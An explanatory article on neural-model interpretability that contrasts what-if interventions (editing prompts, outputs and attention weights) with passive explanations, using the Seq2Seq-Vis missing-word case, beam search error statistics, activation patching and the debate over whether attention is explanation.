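# What-if testing of neural models: editing outputs and attention to see how behaviour changes

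## What-if tests and passive explanations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Translation systems, chatbots and the newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before an answer, all produce text this way. Their behaviour comes from learned numbers, billions of them in the larger models, and nobody can tell from those numbers alone why a model produced a particular sentence.

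Researchers can explain a neural model's behaviour in two broad ways. A passive explanation reads information from the network, such as its weights, gradients or internal states, without changing the run. A what-if test changes one part of the run and compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. The name comes from the "what if" explorations in *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a debugging tool for translation models.

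### How a language model produces text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At any point the text already in place, the prefix, consists of the user's prompt plus whatever tokens the model has produced so far. The network processes the prefix and gives a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends that token to the prefix, and the cycle repeats until a special stop token comes up. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token:

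P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model is given the prefix "The capital of Australia is" and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Sydney" and 0.4 to "Canberra". If the selection rule picks "Sydney", the next step starts from "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

### How attention works

Inside the network every token has a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token in its context. To predict the next token the network has to combine vectors from many positions, and attention is the step that does this. It compares the current position with each available position i and produces a score sᵢ. It turns the scores into weights aᵢ, which are positive and sum to one, and then adds up a second set of vectors, the values vᵢ, in those proportions:

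aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

c = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The first formula is called softmax. For example, a German-to-English model might be translating "die Katze schläft" and about to produce the word "sleeps". We assume that the scores are 0, 1 and 2, and that each value is a single number instead of a vector.

| Source word | Score s | exp(s) | Weight a | Value v | a × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| die | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.90 |
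| Katze | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| schläft | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | 1.81 |

"Schläft" has by far the largest weight, but "die", which has the smallest, supplies half of the result because its value is ten times as large. A picture of the weights alone would not show this contribution, a limitation that Ferrando and colleagues point out.

In the same example, blocking one word also changes the weights of the others. Setting the score of "schläft" to minus infinity makes its exponential, and therefore its weight, zero. The other two weights rise to 0.27 and 0.73, because the weights must still sum to one, and the result goes from 1.81 to 3.42.

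Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used attention of this kind in an encoder-decoder model. The encoder turns the source sentence into one vector per word. Before producing each target word, the decoder performs a single attention step over these vectors, using scores from a small trained network. The weights for all the target words form a grid, with source words along one side and target words along the other. In one of the paper's grids, the strong weights for "European Economic Area" run backwards, matching the French order "zone économique européenne".

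*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has many such steps. The encoder and decoder have six layers each, and every attention step has eight heads side by side, each with its own weights. The encoder attends over the source, while the decoder attends over its own earlier output and, separately, over the source. So 48 heads connect a target word to the source sentence, where the 2014 model had one, and the whole network has 144. The two mechanisms are still closely related. *On the Anatomy of Attention* (2024) reworks the 2014 mechanism step by step into exactly one of those decoder heads.

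GPT-style models keep only the decoder half of the transformer, so the prompt and the answer form one sequence. Each attention head gathers information from the positions up to the current one and adds its result to a running vector, which later layers use as input. Information about a single word can therefore reach the output through many heads and through other words' vectors, so editing one head leaves the other routes open.

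### What passive explanations read off

The simplest passive explanation is the attention map, which displays the weights in the table's fourth column. It shows the proportions in which a head mixed its inputs at one step. A transformer has one map for each head.

Gradient saliency uses the rate at which the score of a chosen output token would change if an input token's vector changed very slightly. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that holds the text fixed, computes these gradients and colours the earlier text accordingly. In the paper's example, a model recommends a quiche to somebody who cannot eat eggs. The colouring draws the developer's attention to a worked example in the prompt that, because of a copying error, recommends onion soup to someone who dislikes onions.

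They add that most such methods do not causally predict what the model will do, but offer them as useful heuristics. One reason is that a slope describes only how the output responds to small changes around the actual input. If an output equals the smaller of x and 1, and x is 3, the slope is zero, although setting x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. The methods are attractive because they need less computation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that backpropagation covers all components in parallel, while an exact intervention needs a fresh run for each.

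A probe is a small, separate classifier. Researchers record a network's internal vectors for many sentences and train the classifier to predict a property of the text from them, such as part of speech or sentiment. High accuracy means the vectors contain information from which the classifier can recover that property.

Explanation by nearest training examples takes one internal vector from the current run and lists the stored training sentences whose vectors are closest to it. Strobelt and colleagues show the twenty closest. The method measures similarity between internal states, so the sentences it lists did not necessarily shape the model's behaviour in training.

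Researchers also use the term "attribution" for a method that deletes a prompt word and measures how much an output's probability drops. This method is a what-if test because it changes the run, even when its results appear in the same kind of coloured display as a gradient.

### Observation and intervention

The standard notation for the difference between reading a value and changing it comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. p(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which x happens to hold. p(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone forces x to hold and lets the rest of the process run as usual, and it can be very different from p(y | x).

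*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a toy network that adds three small whole numbers, i, j and k. It has three internal units. The first computes i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third k. The output copies the second unit and does not depend on the others. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9.

A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error. The unit's value also correlates with the output. Whenever it is 18, the output is at least 18. But overwriting the unit with 18 during the run on 2, 3, 4 leaves the output at 9. The unit's value helps predict the output without affecting it, because i and j feed both the first unit and the second.

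*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to a chatbot that refuses some requests. Let h be the vector at some layer and y a refusal. If p(y | h) differs from p(y), refusal is decodable from that layer, which is all a successful probe can establish. An earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both h and the refusal. To test whether the layer itself affects refusal, researchers have to replace h with another value and compare p(y | do(h)) with the ordinary refusal rate. The result holds only for the prompts and replacement values they tried.

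Published work often fails to distinguish clearly between what-if tests and passive explanations. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. Their count depends on what causal claims they take verbs such as "encodes" to imply, so it measures loose wording more than false results.

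A probe can also be the first step in an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a model's internal vectors and measures how much worse the model does on its main task. Measuring the effect is necessary in practice as well as in theory. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found vectors that no longer affected the answer, even though a probe could read the count from them.

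### Input, output and attention edits

What-if tests on language models differ in where they make a change and what they leave intact. An input edit alters the prompt or source sentence and runs the model again. The trained parameters stay the same, but internal states, attention weights and output tokens may all change. The developer with the onion soup makes an input edit when she corrects the faulty line and reruns the prompt.

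An output edit replaces, inserts or deletes tokens that the model has already produced, then lets the model continue. It leaves the prompt unchanged. The decoder's internal states at every position before the edit also stay the same, because Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer to set the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so that a prediction can depend only on the outputs before it.

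An attention edit overwrites, blocks or boosts the attention weights in one or more heads while the model runs. The prompt and the output so far stay the same, but their words contribute in different proportions.

An output edit cannot show why a model chose the original token, because the edit happens after the model has computed its probabilities. In the "Sydney" example, the model gave "Sydney" 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" changes only the input to the next step. If the model then describes Canberra's parliament correctly, the edit shows how it continues from a prefix that contains "Canberra". The model may have preferred "Sydney" because its training text stated too rarely that Canberra is the capital, or it may have stored that fact and still favoured the city that appears more often next to "Australia". It could produce the same continuation in either case.

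The product formula makes this exact. Each factor depends only on the tokens before it. For a given prefix x and token w, therefore,

p(continuation | x, do(token = w)) = p(continuation | x, token = w)

If a person replaces a model's output "Sydney" with "Canberra", the model assigns the same probabilities to what follows as if it had produced "Canberra" itself. The edit therefore isolates how the token affects later text. To learn how the model arrived at "Sydney", one has to change something that fed into that step: the prompt, an earlier token, or the attention and other internal values at that position.

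### Sufficiency and necessity

When an edit does change the behaviour, it can support the claim that a part is necessary for that behaviour or that it is sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a part as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. Inserting "Canberra" is sufficient for the correct continuation, but it may not have been necessary, since the model might have corrected itself after "Sydney".

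*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how to test a model part's role in a behaviour by copying internal values from one run into another. The experimenter picks a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. Copying the part's clean values into the corrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying its corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it.

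The two tests can give opposite results for the same component. Suppose component C works only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't recover the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, yet corrupting A in the clean run breaks it. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring A recovers the behaviour, and corrupting A doesn't break it because B still works.

In their toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or the word vectors breaks the completion, so all of them are necessary. Only the neuron is sufficient to restore the completion when it is reset to its value from the clean run. But that value already includes the head's contribution, so being sufficient to restore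 the completion is a weaker finding than being able to produce it alone.

In current models too, passive explanations only partly match the results of what-if tests. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compares the stated order of the three features a model cites to explain its output with how necessary and how sufficient each feature proved under intervention. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, on an advisor recommendation task, the correlation was 0.57 for necessity and 0.27 for sufficiency.

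Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard for necessity than Heimersheim and Nanda do. They treat it as a claim that, on one specific input, the output would have been different without this part. Unlike a patient or an economy, a network can be run twice on the same input, with the part and without it. It is hard to decide what to hold fixed, though, because later components may respond to the removal. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, therefore list among the assumptions behind patching that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. None of the ten papers they audited had a section devoted to such assumptions. The sample was small and hand-picked, but the assumption bears on any patching result, however common the omission is.

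## Correcting a translation in Seq2Seq-Vis

Seq2Seq-Vis lets a developer edit a translation model's source sentence, output or attention weights and compare the result with the original run. Strobelt and colleagues, at IBM and Harvard, built it for people who design and train these models. In older, rule-based translation software, a developer could look up the rule behind an error and change it. Strobelt told VentureBeat that nobody can easily write a rule book for a large trained network, and that his team wanted a substitute.

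The main paper refers only to "what if" explorations and questions. The term "what-if testing" came later in 2018. Strobelt used it in the interview for correcting output words and rearranging attention, and it appears in a heading in *Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with SEQ2SEQ-VIS*, a three-page account of the tool by Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018). "What-if analysis" has a broader meaning outside language models. *PRAXA* (2025), which proposes a general grammar for it, cites Seq2Seq-Vis alongside work on radiotherapy and public transport.

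### From source sentence to translation

Strobelt and colleagues divide translation into five stages. The model encodes the source words as vectors, decodes the target words produced so far into separate vectors, attends from the current target position to the source, and predicts a probability for every possible next word. A search procedure then chooses which words to use.

The model needs a search because the most likely word at one step can lead to a poor sentence. For example, "an" may be the most likely next word even though every good continuation starts with a consonant. Checking every possible sentence is infeasible because, as Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, a vocabulary of 32,000 words allows more 20-word translations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

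Beam search is the usual compromise. It keeps a fixed number K of partial translations, known as the beam width. At each step it extends every one of them with every word in the vocabulary, scores the results and keeps the K best. The score is the logarithm of the translation's probability, which is a sum with one term per word:

log P(y | x) = Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source sentence and y is the translation. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so each added word lowers the score. Once the surviving translations have reached the stop token, the one with the highest score, which is the one closest to zero, becomes the output.

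### The missing word

The paper's central case involves a German-to-English model trained on a small dataset. The sentence "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird" means "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets", but the model translates it as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets". An analyst notices this bad translation, which omits "dunkel" (dark), and considers each of the five stages as a possible cause.

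She starts with the encoder. The tool compares the vector for "dunkel" with stored states from 50,000 training sentences. Most of the vector's nearest neighbours belong to forms of the same word. A few are odd, such as "db", but she concludes that the encoder represents the word well.

To check the decoder, she looks up the neighbours of its states at "gets" and "streets". In the training sentences she finds, the next words include "dark", "darker" and "darkness", so the decoder's state is compatible with the right continuation. The attention display has a thick line from the position after "gets" to "dunkel". She takes this as a sign that attention works too, although researchers dispute whether a large attention weight explains the word a model produces.

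She then looks at the predicted probabilities, where "to" ranks slightly above "dark". Strobelt and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that the model was uncertain. They call the ranking a mistake that beam search should repair, because "dark" leads to a more probable sentence overall. The beam search tree shows that the search never kept "dark" in its partial translations. They conclude that the beam was too narrow and cut off the better sentence.

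So far the analyst has judged all five hypotheses by looking at displays, without changing anything. She now makes her first edit by clicking on "dark" in the list of likely next words, and the model completes the sentence correctly.

She could also have tested two of the rejected hypotheses by editing. The tool suggests substitutes for a source word, choosing words with similar vectors in the model. She could have replaced "dunkel" with one of these to see whether it also disappeared from the translation. She could also have moved all the attention at that position onto "dunkel". If "dark" had still ranked below "to", that would have been direct evidence against an attention error, unlike the thick line in the display.

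### Fixing the words so far

Clicking "dark" starts a prefix decode. The tool takes the words before that position, adds "dark", and restricts the search to this single path. Ordinary beam search resumes at the next position. Users can also type a new beginning.

Prefix decoding cannot correct errors in the prefix. "Die längsten Reisen" is plural, but the model had already written "The longest journey begins", so the correction to "dark" leaves "journey" singular.

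Strobelt and colleagues also use prefix decoding on a model that summarises news. The source sentence reports that the Russian defence minister, Ivanov, called for a joint front against global terrorism. The user gets four summaries, ranging from five to thirteen words, by choosing different words from the model's list of candidates. When the user changes "for" to "on", the model adds "on world leaders", which keeps the sentence grammatical. Replacing the first word, "russian", with "moscow" or "russia" makes the summary shorter. The tool locks each choice, so the user can make further changes on top of it.

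Here the user wants to know how one word affects the words after it, and editing the output isolates that effect. Four summaries of one sentence are too few to show how often a small change has such a large effect. But the alternatives all had fairly high probabilities, so at least in this case the length depended on close decisions. The result led the team to add constraints on length and word choice to the underlying translation software.

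Prefix decoding can also work around an error without fixing its cause. One under-trained model repeats itself, writing "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart", and forcing a different word gets it past the loop.

### Overwriting attention

Seq2Seq-Vis demonstrates the attention edit on a small model that rewrites dates such as "March 25, 2000" in the form "2000-03-25". In one run, the model is converting the last digits of a year, and its attention is split between an 8 and a 9 in the source. The user selects the output position and clicks the preferred source character, with more clicks giving it more weight. When the user applies the change, the tool replaces the model's attention weights at that position with the user's.

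In the attention formula c = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, the edit changes the weights aᵢ after the softmax has produced them and leaves the values vᵢ alone. In an invented example, the two characters have weights of 0.5 each and values of 8 and 9, so the result is 8.5. If the user moves all the weight to the first character, the result is 8. The model then predicts the next character from this result and its unchanged decoder state. At later positions it computes its own weights again.

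Strobelt and colleagues took this edit and the manipulation of the beam from a prototype described by Lee, Shin and Kim (2017) in *Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*. The prototype, built at the Korean company Naver, lets users drag the attention weights and watch the probabilities change. One example is an English sentence praising a bass player's "highly distinctive tone". When the weights on "highly" and "tone" were high, the model gave a high probability to the Korean word for a tone of voice. When the weight on "distinctive" was high, it favoured the word for timbre, which is correct for an instrument. The weights clearly affected the choice of word in this example, though it covers only one position in one sentence.

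Lee and colleagues also automated the edit, to make attention maps easier to read. Their program adjusts the attention scores by gradient descent to maximise the probability of a chosen output word. A Korean translation of "As a bass player, he is …" can start with either "bass" or "he", and before the model had chosen one, it gave these source words weights of 0.14 and 0.07. The adjusted weights match source and translation more clearly. However, they are weights that would favour the chosen word, and the model may have produced it with quite different ones.

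### Search error or model error

Forcing "dark" shows that the model can finish the sentence correctly once the word is in place, but not that the search was at fault. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines a search error as a failure to find the highest-scoring translation, and a model error as the model giving a worse translation a higher probability. The loss of "dark" is therefore a search error only if the model scores the corrected sentence higher than the one it first produced. Strobelt and colleagues state that it does, but they report neither score.

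A worked example with invented log-probabilities shows why the scores matter. Suppose that K is 2, and that the two surviving prefixes end in "when it gets", with a score of −4.0, and "when it comes", with a score of −4.6. These are the three best extensions:

| Prefix | Next word | Log-probability of the word | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| … when it comes | to | −0.20 | −4.80 |
| … when it gets | to | −0.92 | −4.92 |
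| … when it gets | dark | −1.02 | −5.02 |

The search keeps the top two rows and drops "dark", as the analyst saw, even though the probability of "dark" after "gets" is 0.36, against 0.40 for "to". With K = 3, the search would have kept "dark". Whether the translation with "dark" would then have ranked first depends on the rest of the sentence. The next table gives two possible sets of invented values for the rest, and we assume that the branch with "comes to" ends up below all of them.

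| Case | Ending | Score so far | Rest of sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | gets to the streets | −4.92 | −2.10 | −7.02 |
| Search error | gets dark in the streets | −5.02 | −1.20 | −6.22 |
| Model error | gets to the streets | −4.92 | −1.00 | −5.92 |
| Model error | gets dark in the streets | −5.02 | −1.80 | −6.82 |

In the search-error case, the correct sentence is about 2.2 times as probable as the wrong one, but the search missed it. In the model-error case, the wrong sentence is about 2.5 times as probable as the correct one, so no improvement to the search would produce the correct one. Clicking on "dark" produces the same good translation in both cases, because a prefix decode compares only sentences that contain the forced word.

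The analyst could settle this by having the unchanged model score both complete sentences the way the search does. The result is uncertain because "dark in the streets" is one word longer than "to the streets", and each extra word lowers the total score.

She could also widen the beam and see whether the output changes. Strobelt and colleagues expect that the model would probably have considered "dark" with a larger K. But in the model-error case above, "dark" stays in the beam at K = 3 and is still left out of the final translation.

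Munz, Väth and colleagues (2021) give a real example of a wider beam in *Visual-Interactive Neural Machine Translation*, which describes a later tool. A model translated the German heading "Beispiele" with the word "Examples" twice. The expected translation appeared among the options only when they raised the beam width to four, and the user could then select it. The narrower search had cut it off, but it may not have had the highest score.

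Stahlberg and Byrne measured how common search errors are. Their program starts from the score that beam search found and explores the tree of translations branch by branch. It abandons a branch once its score falls below that of the best complete translation so far, because every added word lowers the score further. This is slow but guaranteed to find the highest-scoring translation. They ran it with an English-to-German transformer on 2,169 test sentences. BLEU, in the last column, measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

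| Search method | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest word at each step | 73.6% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, K = 10 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0.0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Beam search missed the highest-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences, and these search errors hid an error in the model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to an empty translation, in which the stop token comes first. Exact search, which always found the highest-scoring translation, was therefore almost useless for translating.

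Search errors are so common that the analyst's explanation for the missing "dark" is plausible. But the translation that beam search misses is often worse than the one it finds, so a translation's correctness is a poor guide to whether the model scored it higher. Stahlberg and Byrne also restricted the exact search to translations of the same length as those from beam search. On the 48.3% of the test set used for this comparison, both methods scored 37.0 BLEU. Search errors therefore made no difference to average quality when length was equal, although they may still have made individual translations worse.

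Their figures come from models other than the one that lost "dunkel". An older recurrent network had 58.4% search errors and 47.7% empty best translations, while a larger transformer had 32.1% and 25.8%. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) extended the method from the single best translation to the top-ranked ones to separate model errors more fully from search errors.

A developer who confirms a search error could widen the beam for every sentence, but Stahlberg and Byrne found that larger beams made the translations too short and lowered the BLEU score. Even with K = 100, search errors remained in 53.6% of sentences. Dividing each score by sentence length corrects the shortness, but in the tests on the smaller set, exact search with this correction scored 36.4 BLEU, below the 37.0 of plain beam search. Forcing "dark" in one sentence avoids these side effects but does not change the model's other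 translations.

### Evaluation and later tools

Apart from its use cases, the Seq2Seq-Vis paper contains little evaluation. The team discussed prototypes in regular meetings with experts in machine learning and visualisation, and dropped several designs as a result. Two months after release, the project had more than 5,500 page views and 156 stars on GitHub. These numbers indicate interest in the tool, but the paper reports no experiment testing whether analysts who use it identify the causes of errors correctly.

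Later tools also let users force a word, and added ways to use the correction. Munz and colleagues designed theirs for translators working on whole documents. A user picks or types a word, and beam search continues from the corrected prefix. The program can then retrain the model on the corrections. In a German article on machine translation, the model mistranslated the abbreviation "MÜ", which should become "MT" and appears 29 times. After the team corrected fewer than five occurrences and retrained the model, it translated all or almost all of them correctly. Retraining goes beyond a what-if test because it changes the model's parameters, and therefore its behaviour on other sentences.

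The same work shows why attention is harder to present, let alone edit, in a transformer. When Munz and colleagues averaged the weights across all layers, almost every source word appeared connected to every target word. They instead displayed the decoder's attention to the source in the second-to-last layer, averaged over its heads, because it resembled the map from the older model. Users therefore see only a small, selected part of the network's attention.

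Later tools used the beam search tree for text generation beyond translation. GenNI (Strobelt and others, 2022) applies constraints set by the user to the tree, according to *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023). *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) makes the tree the main workspace for the language models GPT-2 and Bloom. Users can override a chosen word, edit the text or retrain the model. They can also compare trees from slightly different prompts side by side, for example to look for gender bias, and so see how an input edit changes many possible outputs instead of one.

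By 2025, developers were applying the idea to larger units than words. Hippo, from *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), breaks a model's written reasoning into a tree of short passages that users can add to, edit or delete before the model generates a new response. *Vis-CoT* (2025) displays reasoning steps as a graph and lets users flag, prune and graft them. AGDebugger, from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), lets users of programs in which several AI agents exchange messages return to an earlier message, change it and run the agents again from there. Developers also continued to build passive displays, such as ReasonDiag, from *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which highlights faulty reasoning steps, traces how the errors spread and explains their causes in pop-up windows.

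*TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) lets the user replace any token generated by a code-writing model with one of the model's alternatives or with custom text, and the model continues from the new prefix. TokenScope stores the original and the new version as branches of a tree. In one example, a small coding model writes a sorting function, and the user replaces "return" with "print" to see what code follows.

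The tool also displays several measures of uncertainty for each token, including the gap in probability between the two most likely candidates. For "to" and "dark", that gap would have been small. Another measure, perplexity, is based on the average improbability per token across the whole sequence. The Seq2Seq-Vis case had no such score for the complete sentences.

TokenScope either takes the most likely token at each step or samples tokens according to their probabilities, instead of using beam search. When it takes the most likely token, any difference between two branches results from the replaced token. When it samples, the text could have come out differently without any edit, so a single new branch is weak evidence of the token's effect. Users can inspect the attention weights in every head but cannot overwrite them. The tool needs access to those weights and to the token probabilities,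 so it cannot be used with many commercial models. Esmaeili demonstrates it with a walkthrough and, as with Seq2Seq-Vis, reports no test of whether users reach correct conclusions.

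## Changing attention weights without changing the output

The analyst looking for the missing "dark" saw a thick attention line to "dunkel" and ruled out an attention error. She assumed that a large attention weight marks a word the model relied on. Several groups tested this assumption in 2019 by overwriting the attention weights of trained models. The output often stayed the same, and the groups disagreed about what that proved.

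### Scrambled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked with models that read a text and give a single answer, such as whether a film review is positive. A recurrent network reads the words in both directions and produces a vector hᵢ for each one, called its hidden state. A single attention step mixes these states, and a final layer turns the mixture into a probability:

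c = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

ŷ = σ(θ · c)

Here θ is a learned vector, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

In one example, the model gives a hostile review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention map highlights "waste". Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that highlight "was" instead and produce the same probability. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

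They measure changes in the output by total variation distance, which with two classes is the change in the probability of either one. They measure changes in the weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and has a maximum of about 0.69, reached when no word has weight in both sets. Changing the weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives a divergence of 0.37.

In their first experiment, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed and recorded the median change in the output. For the hostile review, the median was 0.006. Across the datasets, many predictions hardly changed even when a single word had received most of the attention.

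The other experiment searches for adversarial weights, which differ from the originals as much as possible while leaving the output almost unchanged:

maximise JSD(a′, a) subject to TVD(ŷ(a′), ŷ(a)) ≤ ε

They set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers. For a large share of the texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. Texts with one dominant word were only slightly harder to attack.

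The main exception was the task of predicting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so the prediction changes sharply when the model stops attending to them.

They also compared the original weights with gradients, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the mean τ for each dataset, or a range of means where the classes or subtasks differ. The averaging model in the last column replaces the recurrent network with a layer that computes each word's vector from that word alone.

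| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | τ, recurrent model | τ, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of a sentence | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of a film review | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| ADR Tweets | Adverse drug reactions | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | World or business news | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
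| Diabetes | Diagnosis | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | Acute or chronic | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| CNN | Questions about news | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI | Questions about short stories | 8–421 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

The effects of deleting one word at a time, an input edit, agreed no better with the recurrent models' attention weights (0.05 to 0.44). The last column suggests this is because a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every hidden state, so a weight on the state at "waste" is not simply a weight on the word "waste".

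Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. They acknowledged that the model's own attention component might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction can have more than one plausible explanation. Both points became central to the reply.

### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the inference from the edited weights. The model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for every text. They never showed that any trained model would produce such weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the adversarial weights do not explain the prediction as well as the original ones.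 Attention also seemed explanatory because the model had learned to attend to particular words, and the edit removes that link.

They also argue that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, give the example of a review with several favourable passages, any of which would justify a positive verdict. A classifier also leaves room for many alternatives, because it reduces the 179 weighted states of an average film review to one number. For question answering, Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the published adversarial examples select another occurrence of the correct word. One of these stories reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. Unsurprisingly, the model can answer from either "garden".

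Their remaining objection is that there is no baseline for how much attention weights can differ between two ordinary training runs. Without one, nobody can judge whether an adversarial set of weights is unusual.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on the binary classification tasks. First, they trained models with uniform attention weights, so that every word counts equally. If such a model does as well as the original, the task doesn't need attention and can't be used to settle the dispute. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at best 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, so they dropped both datasets.

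The baseline was a set of eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, the attention weights were similar from run to run, so very different adversarial weights exceed this normal variation. On texts labelled negative for diabetes, the weights varied widely between ordinary runs, so the adversarial results there are less impressive.

They then tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. A simpler network processes each word independently of its neighbours and combines the results using weights supplied from outside the network. The table gives F1 scores for this word-by-word model and, for comparison, the recurrent model.

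| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
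| Word-by-word, weights from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simpler network did better with the recurrent model's weights than with the weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the recurrent model's weights are not arbitrary. They pick out words that are informative even to a model that sees each word in isolation.

The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test. Instead of searching for weights text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to match the original's predictions while attending differently. Its training loss is

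TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(a⁽ᵃ⁾ ‖ a⁽ᵇ⁾)

where a marks the adversary, b the original model, KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. On film reviews, the adversary reached a mean divergence of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original. On the diabetes task, it kept the original score of 0.775 at a divergence of 0.409, but fell to 0.690 at 0.646.

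So models can make the same predictions with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their results support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but they think the text-by-text search considerably exaggerated how easy it is. Their defence rests more on the last row of the table, where the adversary's weights were worse guides than uniform ones on SST and IMDB. Anemia was an exception, which they attribute partly to such records having few telltale words and partly to the adversary's weights staying closer to the originals.

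But the trained adversary has its own hidden states. It could have learned to store the evidence from "waste" in the state at "was" and then attend to "was". Its attention map would then look very different even though it relied on the same word as the original model, and its weights would be of little use to a network that processes "was" in isolation. The poor scores in the last row are consistent with this. The adversary therefore shows what another model could have done, while Jain and Wallace's edits, though artificial, show how the original model's final layer responds to other weights.

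### One output position at a time in translation

Results from classifiers may not carry over to translation, where a model has to choose among tens of thousands of words at every step. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that altering attention weights did much more damage in sentence-pair tasks and text generation than in classifying single texts.

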